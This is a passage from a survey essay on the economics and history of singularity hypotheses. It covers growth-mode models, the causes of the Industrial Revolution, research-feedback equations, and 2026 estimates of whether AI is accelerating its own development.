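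Robin Hanson prefers a few jumps to one smooth curve. Hanson (1998), in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*, divides two million years of output into modes, each with its own steady growth rate. The version he favoured in his revision of May 2000 has three:

| Mode | Doubling time | When it became dominant |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | 224,000 years | About 2,000,000 BC |
| Farming | 909 years | About 4900 BC |
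| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 |

World output doubled about 250 times as fast under farming as under foraging, and about 140 times as fast under industry as under farming. If the next growth mode brings a similar jump, output will double every 1.3 to 2.3 weeks.

The range looks precise because it comes from only two jumps, plus an earlier one from the growth of animal brains to foraging. Its starting point is also doubtful, since the world economy has never doubled in anything close to 6.3 years. Hanson explains that industry blends in slowly with what came before, but his own formula implies growth of about 5.5 per cent a year by 2020, or a doubling in twelve or thirteen years. Output took nineteen years to double between 2000 and 2019.

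Hanson's alternative model adds four exponentials together. It gives industry a more believable doubling time of 15 years and puts the next growth mode's doubling time anywhere from about 18 days to 4 years. When fitted only to data before 1900, it predicted that output would grow 35-fold in the twentieth century, close to the actual 37-fold. The model Hanson favours predicted 22-fold growth.

The date of the next transition is even harder to predict. If each mode lasts until output has grown as much as it did under the previous ones, the next transition should have come in 1976 or 1996. Hanson's other ways of counting gave dates between 2067 and 2120. In a later post, *Testing My Growth Model*, he expects the next transition within a century or so and says that the transition itself should take less than five years. This prediction is testable, but checking it could take about a century.

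Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy, argues in *A note on historical economic growth* that the choice between the smooth curve and the jumps matters less than it seems, because both point to explosive growth this century. He admits that his overall case would be somewhat weaker without the smooth curve. It might be weaker than he allows, because the smooth curve at least comes with a mechanism that people can test. Hanson's main suggestion about the jumps is that each mode needs an economy of a certain size before it can start, but nobody knows what size the next mode needs or whether there will be one.

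### What the early numbers are worth

Early world population figures are rough estimates. Roodman uses error margins from a climate database of 25 per cent either way for 1700, 75 per cent for AD 1 and 100 per cent for 10,000 BC. When he moved all his figures up or down by these margins, the middle date stayed between 2043 and 2050, so plain inaccuracy is less of a problem than one might expect.

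Most published figures for early populations copy or adjust earlier ones, so their agreement is little evidence that they are accurate. Figures for world output before about 1500 are worse. They are mostly population multiplied by a guess at income per person, so they largely track population. Roodman assumes an income of $400 per person in 10,000 BC, and between the dates for which he has estimates, he assumes income rose and fell with population. His series therefore has income falling after the Black Death, when historians think surviving Europeans grew richer.

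Hanson's foraging mode rests on two doubtful population figures, about 10,000 people two million years ago and half a million around 750,000 BC. They imply five or six doublings in 1.25 million years, which gives almost exactly his doubling time. But the first figure comes from genetic evidence about a breeding population, which can be much smaller than the total. The second comes from a 1984 paper by Kenneth Weiss, and Roodman noticed that Weiss's own inputs multiply to 9.65 million, not half a million. When Roodman wrote to him, Weiss readily assumed that there was a mistake. The usual estimate for 10,000 BC is about 4 million, so with the corrected figure, population fell over the intervening 740,000 years instead of growing steadily.

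Some researchers measure progress by lists of milestones, such as the first cells, language, farming and the computer, instead of by population or output. Andrey Korotayev, who works in "big history", the study of the past from the Big Bang onwards, analysed two such lists in 2018. Kurzweil had used one, and the Russian physicist Alexander Panov had compiled the other independently. In both, the pace of milestones fitted a hyperbola almost perfectly. The curve reaches infinity in 2029 for Kurzweil's list and in 2027 for Panov's. Korotayev noted that these dates are close to von Foerster's, but he expects change to slow after that point, as population growth did.

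The good fit is weaker evidence than it looks, because people choose milestones in hindsight and remember recent ones better. Suppose someone lists events from 10,000, 1,000, 100 and 10 years ago. The gaps are 9,000, 900 and 90 years, so the rate of change appears to approach infinity today. Someone who made such a list in 1300 would have put that point in 1300. Kurzweil's and Panov's dates fall a decade or two after they wrote, which is what this bias would produce if the lists also thin out near the present.

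### S-curves and their ceilings

The forecaster Theodore Modis compiled much of the data behind Kurzweil's list but draws the opposite conclusion. In *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, Modis (2012) derives his S-curves from the rule that growth is proportional both to what has already grown and to the room that remains, as with rabbits in a fenced field. This rule gives the logistic curve, *M*/(1 + e^(−*a*(*t* − *t*₀))), where *M* is the ceiling, *a* sets the steepness and *t*₀ is the midpoint.

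This curve differs from an exponential by 1 per cent when it reaches 1 per cent of its ceiling, and by 15 per cent when it reaches 13 per cent. Modis thinks that a trend starts to have serious effects on society at about this stage. He concludes from examples such as American oil and world population that it can then grow only another 7-fold to 14-fold, which is too little for a singularity.

The same arithmetic makes his method hard to use. If the two curves are almost identical until growth is well advanced, early data can't reveal where the ceiling is, and Modis's own forecasts illustrate this:

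- He expected American growth to slow progressively from 2013. The economy grew by about a quarter in the next ten years, against about a fifth in the previous ten, which included a severe recession.
- He expected the number of transistors on a processor to rise less than eightfold before levelling off. Apple's M3 Max of 2023 has 92 billion, about thirty times as many as the Intel chip he used as his latest point.
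- He put the ceiling for internet use at 72 per cent of Americans, and at 33 per cent of people outside the United States and Europe for the following decade. More than nine in ten Americans are now online, and so are about two-thirds of people worldwide.

His curve for world population has been much more accurate than his forecast for oil. Fracking raised American oil production above its 1970 peak in 2018.

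*Singularity Hypotheses* printed replies from Vinge and Kurzweil directly after the chapter. Kurzweil's long-standing answer to this kind of objection is that each technology follows an S-curve, but another takes over when it flattens, as transistors took over from vacuum tubes. Fracking is a good example from outside computing. Modis answers that a series of S-curves is part of a larger S-curve, and in *There Will Be No Singularity* (2011) he adds that slow periods separate the smaller curves. That may be true, but it leaves the ceiling of the larger curve unknown.

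Vinge's 1993 argument depends much less on growth curves. He expects the break to come when somebody builds a mind better than ours, so an S-curve would prevent it only by levelling off below that point. A further 14-fold increase might be enough to reach it.

### Why Britain industrialised

The Industrial Revolution appears as a single bend on a graph of world output. Historians have argued for a century about what caused it, and the answer affects what to expect from another such transition.

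Population alone doesn't explain why the Industrial Revolution began in Britain, since China had more than twenty times as many people in 1750. A follower of Kremer can reply that Europe and Asia shared one pool of ideas, so the first breakthrough could have come from anywhere on the two continents, but other causes must still explain the place and much of the timing.

Robert Allen, an economic historian, thinks the Industrial Revolution began in Britain because labour there was expensive and coal was cheap, so it paid to invent machines that used energy to save labour. He calculated that a spinning jenny, an early machine for spinning cotton, earned a return of about 38 per cent in Britain and 2.5 per cent in France, and lost money in India. By these figures, French manufacturers were sensible to ignore it. Jane Humphries and Benjamin Schneider dispute the premise that British labour was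 expensive, because they found that women who spun by hand earned very little.

If Allen is right, a further transition should start where wages are high compared with the cost of computing and electricity, because employers will not replace a worker with a machine that costs more, even if it can do the job. The transition should then spread as the machines get cheaper.

Joel Mokyr, who shared the 2025 Nobel prize in economics, puts more weight on what people knew. Earlier bursts of invention died out because craftsmen knew that a technique worked but not why, and so couldn't improve it for long. In eighteenth-century Europe, scientists and craftsmen began to correspond and read each other's work, and each invention suggested others. His theory implies that acceleration lasts only as long as understanding grows along with practice. That could be a problem for current AI, because engineers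 can build systems whose workings they can't explain, though they can also run experiments far faster than any craftsman could.

Other historians emphasise institutions. In a 1989 article, Douglass North and Barry Weingast argued that the revolution of 1688 put the Crown under Parliament's control, which made property safer and investment more attractive. Critics answer that property was already fairly safe, and that the Dutch had similar advantages earlier but did not industrialise first. In *Growth Over the Very Long Run*, Jones combines institutions with the population loop in one model and finds that the most important change was an increase in the share of output that went to inventors.

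Institutions also determine whether people who lose from a new technology can stop it. When English textile workers smashed machines in 1812, Parliament made machine-breaking a capital crime and the government sent in troops. A government that needed the workers' votes might have acted differently. On this account, the next transition depends on whether those who expect to lose from it have political power, which growth curves don't measure.

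These explanations can all be partly true, but Hanson's and Roodman's forecasts leave them all out and treat the change as something that happens when an economy reaches a certain size.

The Industrial Revolution, the best documented discontinuity in economic history, also happened slowly. Nicholas Crafts and Knick Harley estimated that British output grew by about 1.4 per cent a year from 1780 to 1801, and by about 1.9 per cent a year over the next thirty years. Population growth absorbed most of this increase. National statistics did not yet exist, but even if they had, the change would have been hard to see in them for about two generations.

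### Engels' pause

Wages lagged even further behind. Allen calculated that British output per worker rose by 46 per cent between 1780 and 1840, but real wages rose by only 12 per cent. He named this period "Engels' pause" after Friedrich Engels, who described the misery of English workers in 1845. Between 1840 and 1900 output per worker rose by 90 per cent and real wages by 123 per cent, so workers eventually caught up. Allen argues that the new machines made capital scarce and profits high. Owners reinvested the profits, and once there was enough capital, wages rose.

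The dispute is mainly over how to measure wages. In 1983 Peter Lindert and Jeffrey Williamson estimated that workers' real wages almost doubled between 1820 and 1850. In 1998 Charles Feinstein, using better data on prices, unemployment and family size, found that working-class living standards rose by less than 15 per cent between the 1780s and the 1850s. Allen's pause relies heavily on Feinstein's work. More recently, Jane Humphries and Jacob Weisdorf used the pay of workers on annual contracts and found that yearly incomes grew earlier and faster than day wages suggest. Part of the difference is that people were working more days, which raised their incomes but hardly improved their welfare.

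The cause is also disputed. Britain fought France for most of the years from 1793 to 1815, restricted grain imports until 1846 and doubled its population in the first half of the nineteenth century. All of these held real wages down, so machines do not explain the whole pause. Even so, wages cannot be predicted from a forecast of rapid growth in total output alone, and in this case they may have lagged behind output for most of a working lifetime.

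### Work left for historians

Historians have written a great deal about past transitions but very little about what they imply for singularity hypotheses. The most useful addition would be more cases, such as the several regions where people independently invented farming. Archaeologists could compare whether growth in each region accelerated smoothly or jumped. Roodman considered fitting his model to separate continents, but found the population series too short and uncertain. Radiocarbon dates, which show how the number of settlements changed in each region, could supply better series.

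Failed transitions deserve as much attention as the successful one. Song China had large ironworks and printed books in the eleventh century, and the Dutch Republic was the richest country in Europe in the seventeenth. The sociologist Jack Goldstone calls these common periods of growth "efflorescences". If most accelerations die out, we should usually expect a new one to do the same, and a count of past cases would show how often they do.

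Milestone lists need a different kind of test. A historian could collect lists of great inventions published in 1750, 1850 and 1950, and fit the same type of hyperbola to each. If the curves always reached infinity shortly after their lists were published, the apparent acceleration would come from the way people remember history. If the curves from all three periods reached infinity in the 2020s, Korotayev's result would be much harder to dismiss.

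## Economics: whether research can feed on itself

In the past, growth accelerated because more people produced more ideas. Machines that do research could take the place of those extra people, since a laboratory can run more machines whenever it has more chips or better software. The result would be research feedback, in which better technology increases research output, which in turn improves technology.

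Growth theorists already have an equation for this. The economist Charles Jones published it in 1995, with human researchers in mind:

d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *S*^λ × *A*^φ

Here *A* is the level of technology, d*A*/d*t* is how much it improves per year, *S* is research effort and *k* is a constant that sets the units.

The exponent λ measures how much a larger research effort speeds up progress at any one time. If λ is 1, twice as many researchers make twice as much progress. λ is usually lower because researchers duplicate each other's work. At 0.5, a laboratory needs four times as many researchers to double its progress.

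The exponent φ describes how past discoveries affect new ones. They can help, as computers help chip designers, or they can leave only the harder problems unsolved. If φ is 0, a constant research staff improves technology by the same amount every year, so the percentage improvement falls over time. A constant staff can sustain a constant percentage improvement only if φ is 1.

Now suppose that machines do all the research, and let *A* stand for how much research a given stock of chips can do. If better software doubles *A*, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers, so *S* rises in proportion to *A*. Putting *A* in place of *S* gives

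d*A*/d*t* = *k* × *A*^(λ + φ)

Growth then explodes if λ + φ is greater than 1. When φ is below 1, this is equivalent to λ/(1 − φ) being greater than 1. That ratio is the returns to research, *r*, meaning the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research input doubles. If *r* is above 1, each doubling of research more than doubles technology, which allows research to more than double again, whereas if *r* is below 1, each round yields less than the last.

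### Ten years at three exponents

Suppose that *A* starts at 1 and initially grows at 50 per cent a year, compounded continuously. A small difference in λ + φ then has a huge effect:

| λ + φ | *r*, if λ is 0.5 | Growth rate after ten years | *A* after ten years | What happens later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.83 | 33% a year | About 58 | Growth continues at an ever lower rate |
| 1 | 1 | 50% a year | About 148 | Growth stays at 50% |
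| 1.15 | 1.43 | 200% a year | About 10,300 | *A* reaches infinity after 13.3 years |

Even in the first case, technology improves 58-fold in a decade, which could change a great deal. Showing that *r* is below 1 would therefore rule out an explosion but not very fast progress.

No real technology could follow the last case to its end. After 13 years *A* would be about 48 billion and doubling every 13 days, but a new chip design takes years to reach a factory. Every computation needs some energy, and some software has little room left to improve. For example, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

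The philosopher Toby Ord points out a further limit in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Designing, training and testing a successor takes time. Growth can reach infinity only if these rounds shorten so quickly that infinitely many of them fit into a finite period. If no round can take less than a month, say, *A* is finite at every date, however much each round adds. Ord thinks it plausible that growth would speed up for a while, settle into a very fast exponential and eventually level off. (He uses the letter *r* for λ + φ itself, which is a different number from the ratio above, although both pass 1 together.)

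Ord also shows that nobody can confirm an explosion by measuring returns over a short period, because the outcome depends on returns at levels of technology that no one has reached. A measured *r* above 1 still provides limited evidence for an explosion.

Models like these predate the current interest in them. Anders Sandberg, then at the Future of Humanity Institute, surveyed them in a paper he presented in 2010 and published in 2013. He found nine different meanings of "singularity" and compared models that ranged from rough sketches to full growth equations. He concluded that even slightly increasing returns tend to produce radical growth, and that copyable minds, such as AIs or brain emulations, would make such growth likely.

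The conclusion depends on the assumptions about how hard research gets. In 1985 the AI pioneer Ray Solomonoff imagined AIs taking over the work of making computers faster. If the first doubling of speed takes two years, the AIs then think twice as fast and need only one year for the next, then half a year, and speed becomes infinite after four years. In Jones's equation, this means setting both λ and φ to 1, so that researchers never duplicate work and their problems never get harder.

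### Ideas are getting harder to find

The best-known evidence that research gets harder comes from Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones, John Van Reenen and Michael Webb. In 2020 they compared research effort with results in several industries and in the American economy overall. Doubling the density of computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Across the economy, research productivity, meaning the percentage growth that a given research effort produces, was halving about every 13 years.

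Falling research productivity shows only that φ is below 1, although people often cite it as proof that research can't feed on itself. An explosion is still possible if λ is greater than 1 − φ. Chip density grew by about 35 per cent a year while research effort grew by about 7 per cent, which puts *r* at about 5. The same method gives only about a third for the whole economy. Research productivity fell in both cases, but only chips had returns high enough for an explosion. Chip research still did not explode, because faster chips could not replace the people who designed them or the factories that made them.

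These figures also depend on the choice of units. If a chip's usefulness rises only with the square root of its density, *r* is 2.5 instead of 5. For AI, the relevant quantity is how much research a given amount of computing can do, and nobody has a good way to measure that.

Philippe Aghion, Benjamin Jones and Charles Jones asked in 2017 what would happen if machines gradually took over research tasks. As long as people must do some essential tasks, those tasks can hold back the rest. If machines do everything, growth can explode even though ideas keep getting harder to find. World Commerce Review's *Supercharging AI into explosive growth* summarises the question as whether diminishing returns or self-improvement is stronger. The three economists also distinguished growth whose rate rises for ever from growth that reaches infinity on a particular date. I. J. Good's claim that an ultraintelligent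 machine would "unquestionably" lead to an intelligence explosion therefore needs the unstated premise that returns to research are high enough.

### One laboratory or the whole economy

If research can feed on itself, it might do so inside one laboratory or only across a whole economy. Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about this on their shared blog in 2008 and in a public debate in 2011.

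Yudkowsky expected a local explosion, in which a single project might build a self-improving program and overtake the rest of the world within weeks or less. He pointed to human evolution, which gave people the ability to build cities and rockets with brains only about three or four times the size of a chimpanzee's and similar in structure. He took this to mean that a modest improvement in a mind's design can produce enormous gains, which its owner need not share with anyone.

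Hanson accepted that growth might become extremely fast, but he thought many people and firms would share in it. Farming and industry spread because people copied and traded with the first to adopt them. In his view, intelligence consists of many separate skills and pieces of knowledge, and no small team could produce them faster than everyone else combined.

The disagreement is largely about how much of each improvement stays with the firm that makes it. Suppose that each doubling of one firm's technology leads to another 0.6 of a doubling through its own research and, if a rival can copy it, 0.5 of a doubling at the rival. If both firms keep their work secret, each one's chain of improvements dies away. If they copy each other, each doubling leads to 1.1 further doublings in total, and the industry accelerates though neither firm could alone. A study of only one firm could therefore miss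 the acceleration. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) addresses part of this problem by modelling the whole process of evaluating, training and deploying new systems rather than an isolated AI. It also includes the delay before an improvement raises research productivity.

AI can also improve through an economic loop that needs no secrecy. Better AI earns money, which buys more chips and data, which make better AI. Hanson's argument fits this loop well because the loop depends on customers and suppliers. It is slower than a loop in software because chip factories take years to build.

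Yudkowsky and Hanson each look partly right so far. General methods with little hand-built knowledge have produced most of the recent progress, as Yudkowsky would have expected. But these methods have needed huge amounts of money and hardware, and several firms have kept pace with one another, which is closer to Hanson's view. The dispute remains open because Yudkowsky expected the explosion to start only when machines could do the research themselves.

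### Estimates for AI software

In a 2025 report for Forethought, a research group in Oxford, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson responded to sceptics' common objection that AIs could not build better chips quickly enough for an intelligence explosion. They argued that AIs might not need new chips, because better training methods, data and network designs can make existing ones do more. They called an explosion driven by these improvements a software intelligence explosion.

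Estimating *r* for software requires two growth rates, one for the efficiency of programs and one for the research that went into them. In 2024 Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho estimated *r* for several kinds of software, including about 0.8 for a chess program and 1.4 for image recognition. In 2025 Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a range from 0.4 to 3.6 for AI software, with a middle value of 1.2. The middle value implies an explosion if AIs do all the research, but the range extends far below 1.

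Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) make the most careful estimate of *r* so far in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*. Under steady growth, *r* equals the growth rate of software efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. They assume that the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year, so software efficiency triples. The number of researchers and the computing power available for experiments have also grown about threefold a year, so *r* comes out at 1, exactly on the boundary.

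The inputs are too uncertain to support a value that precise. Published estimates of yearly software progress range from 1.5-fold for small systems to 10-fold for all stages of training combined. If research effort still grows threefold, these imply an *r* of about 0.4 and 2.1, respectively. Part of the spread arises because the estimates don't all cover the same stages of training.

An *r* of 1 would be enough to keep growth steady if AIs did all the research, but they don't yet. Cunningham and colleagues therefore ask how much more research each improvement in AI produces. They measure AI ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many tests into one score. Doubling software efficiency raises the score by about 4.5 points. For the loop to sustain itself when *r* is 1, those 4.5 points must double research effort, so each point must add about 15 per cent.

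They put the recent figure at about 9 per cent a point. Between February 2025 and the release of Claude Opus 4.8, the best score among the Anthropic models they compare rose by 16 points. Anthropic's engineers said in a survey that AI had made them about four times as productive, and a fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent a point. Reaching the threshold would have required a roughly tenfold gain.

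This calculation suggests that the loop is not yet self-sustaining, but both figures it compares are uncertain. The fourfold gain is Anthropic's own figure, and the economists think it is probably much too high. Technical workers in a separate survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would mean a return of only 2 to 4 per cent per point. But if software efficiency improves tenfold a year and nothing else in the calculation changes, the threshold drops to about 7 per cent, and the loop would already have passed it. The economists also expect the return per point to rise, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2.

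Two of them, writing for METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI systems, call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Ramez Naam, a technologist and science fiction writer, is more sceptical. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, published the same month as the economists' paper, he estimates that the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. Cunningham and colleagues' central figures imply that less than a doubling would be enough.

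### Scarce computing power

AI researchers learn what works mostly by running experiments, and these need chips. According to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, OpenAI used about 90 per cent of its research computing in 2024 for experiments and 10 per cent for the final training of models. Automated researchers might therefore spend most of their time waiting for results.

How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace another when their relative costs change. Suppose researchers and experiments carry equal weight and the supply of chips for experiments is fixed. If the elasticity is 0.5, even an infinite number of researchers would only double the total research effort. If it is 1, a thousand times as many researchers would raise the total about 32-fold, and the increase would be larger at higher elasticities.

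Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate this elasticity in 2025 with data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Their first method suggested that researchers could easily replace computing power. Their second method, which took into account that useful experiments may have to grow along with the largest models, suggested that researchers could hardly replace it at all. The data are too thin to choose between the two results, so the most important number in the dispute remains very uncertain.

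There are good arguments on both sides. Better software reduces the computing power that experiments need, and cleverer researchers would waste fewer experiments. But some improvements work only in very large training runs. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that software progress has been about 2.5-fold a year at the largest scale and 1.5-fold at small scale. In the extreme case, an AI might discover a method that is useless until someone builds a bigger data centre. Perhaps, though, researchers found such methods because their employers kept buying more chips, and would otherwise have found different ones.

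Progress could also stall because AI improves only some parts of AI development. Suppose training a model has two steps that each take half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Cutting that step's computing needs to zero would double overall efficiency, and then progress would stop. Cunningham and colleagues call this temporary acceleration a growth spurt. They think one is likely because AIs will be better at problems where a program can check the answer quickly.

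Cunningham and colleagues measure the loop another way, from a laboratory's research budget. They assume, as the blogger who reviewed *Singularity Hypotheses* did, that a well-run firm balances its spending on researchers and experiments. If so, the share of the budget spent on running AI researchers shows how much they contribute at the margin. Older data suggest that one ECI point is worth between 15 and 35 per cent more copies of an AI. At 35 per cent, the loop would sustain itself only if about half of the research budget went on running AIs, and at 15 per cent even the whole budget would not quite be enough.

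No laboratory publishes that share, but it is rising quickly. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the proportion of its research computing used for coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. That proportion may have started near zero, and the comparison between one better AI and many copies comes from older models, so this calculation is another rough guide.

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, Naam argues that running more AIs in parallel lets them solve many problems faster, but brings rapidly diminishing returns in their ability to solve harder ones. That amounts to a very low λ for difficult research. He admits that the experimental data are limited and that a better way of dividing up the work could change the result.

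### Evidence that AI is speeding up its own development

In July 2025 the policy research centre CSET held a workshop on automated AI research. Some observers at the time saw signs of a coming acceleration, and others saw only another step in the long history of software tools. There was little to measure, but interviews with AI researchers suggested that automation might make progress 2 to 20 times faster, according to Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself*, and Davidson thought capabilities might rise a thousandfold in a year.

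Much more evidence appeared in 2026, most of it from the laboratories themselves:

| Result | Who supplied it | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| AI completed 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from 1% five months earlier | Anthropic, using its own models as raters | Share of work |
| Engineers are four times as productive | Anthropic's engineers | Their own impressions |
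| Each engineer adds eight times as much code per day as in 2024 | Anthropic | Amount of code |
| AI routinely completes research tasks that would take staff days | OpenAI | Length of tasks |
| Capabilities improve about twice as fast as before October 2025 | METR, using Anthropic's data | Test scores |

Some of these figures measure effort or activity, which can rise without much more progress. More code, for example, is useful only if someone needs it. Simon Willison, a programmer and blogger, describes an OpenAI chart in which the median researcher's daily spending on coding agents rose from almost nothing in February to about $600 in late August (Willison, 2026). The chart shows that researchers found the agents worth using, or at least that their employer was willing to pay for them, but it doesn't show what the researchers discovered with their help.

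Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering, explains why speeding up one task a lot may speed up the whole only a little. If AI did 26 per cent of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the work as a whole would go only 1.35 times as fast. In practice AI also helps people with the other 74 per cent, but people still have to check its work. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic.

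In September Anthropic said that it had not found a sustained twofold acceleration in its progress. The same month, *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a GovAI paper by Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and many others, warned of such an explosion. Its co-authors include OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, and it cites figures from both companies.

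Their main argument is that a few thousand people now work on the most advanced AI, and automation could add the equivalent of millions. In Jones's equation, a thousandfold increase in researchers would make progress about 32 times as fast at first if λ is 0.5, and less if experiments are a bottleneck. GovAI says that preliminary evidence suggests the loop could overcome diminishing returns and tasks that are hard to automate. According to InfoCom's *Ερευνητές ζητούν κρατικό έλεγχο πριν από μια πιθανή «έκρηξη νοημοσύνης»* (2026), a Greek news report, the authors acknowledge that those same obstacles, or a shortage of hardware, could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion.

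The strongest evidence that AI is speeding up research is METR's later investigation inside Anthropic, which the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summarises in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. METR found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI was probably responsible for most of the acceleration. Unreleased models account for part of the difference from earlier estimates. With public models alone, progress looks more like a single jump followed by a return to the old rate.

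METR's staff had not expected so much acceleration, which makes it less likely that their expectations biased the finding. But Anthropic redacted much of the evidence, including the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders cannot check whether the acceleration is likely to continue. The finding also does not establish the value of *r*. Research could double in speed once, because AI has taken over the easier tasks, and then continue at the new pace. Anthropic's supply of chips was also growing, whereas a self-sustaining loop must keep accelerating without extra chips or staff.

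Economists still lack a measurement of how much research slows down when either people or computing power is scarce. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that laboratories give randomly chosen teams different amounts of staff and computing power, and compare what they achieve. Since this would be expensive, they also suggest asking research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. If doubling the researchers alone would achieve almost nothing, a lack of computing power would soon limit what large numbers of automated researchers could do.

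## Economics: bottlenecks, wages and ownership

Even if advances in research speed up further research, and AI becomes enormously better at some kinds of work within a few years, the whole economy could still grow quite slowly, because most products need several kinds of work. For example, if software could draw the plans for a house in a second, builders would still have to put the roof on.

Economists describe this with a production function, a formula that gives the output from any combination of inputs. The usual one here has a constant elasticity of substitution. For two equally important tasks it is

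*Y* = (½ × *X*₁^ρ + ½ × *X*₂^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = 1 − 1/σ

*Y* is output, *X*₁ and *X*₂ are the amounts of each task that get done, and σ is the elasticity. (If σ is exactly 1, output is the square root of *X*₁ × *X*₂.) Above 1, people can make do with more of whichever task is cheap. Below 1, they need both. If both tasks start at 1 and the first then improves a hundredfold, the result depends almost entirely on σ:

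| Elasticity | Output after a hundredfold improvement | Ceiling if the first task improves without limit |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.98 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 512 |
| 1 | 10 | None |
| 2 | About 30 | None |

At an elasticity of 0.5, the second task is a severe bottleneck, since any further improvement in the first can add almost nothing. At 0.9, the ceiling is a 512-fold increase. An elasticity below 1 therefore rules out infinite growth from one task but still allows a great deal of growth.

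The example also keeps the same number of people on each task. If they can move freely to the task that hasn't improved, output at an elasticity of 0.5 rises 3.3-fold instead of 1.98-fold, and its ceiling rises from twofold to fourfold. Output therefore depends more on how easily draughtsmen can become roofers than on another hundredfold improvement in the drawing software.

### Nordhaus's tests

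The Yale economist William Nordhaus asked what an approaching singularity would look like in ordinary economic statistics. The revised draft of *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?* (Nordhaus 2017) models an economy with a fixed number of workers and a stock of "information capital", meaning computers and software, that improves by 10 per cent a year. The first version (Nordhaus 2015) used a slightly different set of tests, and the paper appeared in a journal in 2021.

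With an elasticity of 1.25 between the two, growth goes off his chart after about 70 years, although the rate of improvement never changes. Firms keep shifting from labour to information capital until the economy consists almost entirely of information capital, which then produces more of itself. This route to a singularity doesn't need research feedback. If the elasticity is below 1, however, even very fast improvement in computing eventually stops mattering to growth.

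Nordhaus first tested whether consumers speed up growth by spending a growing share of their money on whatever is improving fastest. Across up to 89 categories of American spending since 1929, those whose prices fell fastest tended to take a slightly smaller share of spending, which lowers growth by at most about 0.1 percentage points a year.

His other tests concern production. If the model is right, capital should take a rising share of income, the capital stock should grow ever faster relative to output, and computers and software should make up a growing share of that stock. A final test allows for the possibility that computers are improving faster than the statistics show. If they are, the firms that use them, such as airlines, should have unexplained gains in productivity.

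The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Tracking the economic singularity* keeps three of the six tests up to date and explains why it dropped the other three. The last column shows the status on 1 July 2026.

| Prediction | Nordhaus's American data | His result | Since then |
|---|---|---|---|
| The elasticity between capital and labour is above 1 | Close to 1, on either side | Ambiguous | Dropped as too hard to measure regularly |
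| Productivity growth rises | It peaked in the 1950s and was 1.0% a year in 2000–14 | Negative | No break from recent levels |
| Capital's share of income rises | Up nearly half a percentage point a year since 2000 | Positive, with a singularity around 2100 | Still rising |
| Capital grows ever faster relative to output | The ratio fell by 0.5% a year in 1960–90 and 0.2% in 2000–12 | Negative | Dropped because it could move either way |
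| Information capital's share of all capital rises | Software, research and other intellectual property went from 2.8% in 1960 to 6.4% in 2012 | Positive, but more than 100 years away | Still rising |
| Productivity outside computing rises fast | No broad increase | Negative | Dropped for lack of regular data |

In Nordhaus's simulation, economic growth passes 20 per cent a year, his definition of a singularity, when capital receives about 80 per cent of income. If capital's share kept rising at the rate it has since 2000, that would happen in 2100, give or take 20 years.

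The Stanford Digital Economy Lab now tracks twelve indicators, including interest rates and electricity generation. It rates two as strong evidence of transformation, four as mild and six as neutral, and finds nothing decisive. The two strong indicators are capital's share of income and the share of software and research in business capital. But both were rising long before ChatGPT. The lab's method compares each indicator with what would have happened if its trend had stopped in 2010, so an old trend that continues can be rated as strong evidence.

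Dropping the capital-output test was reasonable. In Nordhaus's own equations, output becomes proportional to capital near the singularity, after adjusting for quality, so the ratio should level off rather than accelerate.

The post *Failed Singularity Model*, on Hanson's blog, counts four of the six original predictions as having the wrong sign. This is good evidence against a gradual singularity of the kind Nordhaus modelled, but much weaker evidence against a sudden one. Nordhaus notes that the elasticity need not stay constant, and a machine that can replace an accountant is a much closer substitute for labour than a spreadsheet is. In the forum discussion *Are we approaching the singularity?*, one contributor accepted the results as evidence against an early singularity, but objected that they come from a fairly small amount of short-term data and a model with strong assumptions about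 technology.

### Modest growth or explosive growth

Daron Acemoglu, who shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics, published the best-known low estimate that year in *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI*. He multiplied the share of work that AI would take over by the average cost saving. He estimated that AI could do about 20 per cent of tasks, weighted by their economic value, and that firms would find it profitable to automate 23 per cent of those within ten years, or 4.6 per cent of all tasks. He expected automation to cut the cost of these tasks by 14.4 per cent, which would raise productivity by 0.66 per cent over the decade.

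No plausible increase in the cost savings would produce explosive growth. Even if firms automated every task on his list and halved its cost, productivity would rise by only 10 per cent in ten years. His estimate depends most on which tasks are on the list. The list relies on 2023 ratings of what language models could do and on the assumption that AI won't transform science or create valuable new kinds of work within the decade.

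In *Explosive growth from AI automation*, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023) assume AI that can replace people in most or all tasks at a realistic cost. They give three arguments that such AI could cause explosive growth, which they define as more than 30 per cent a year.

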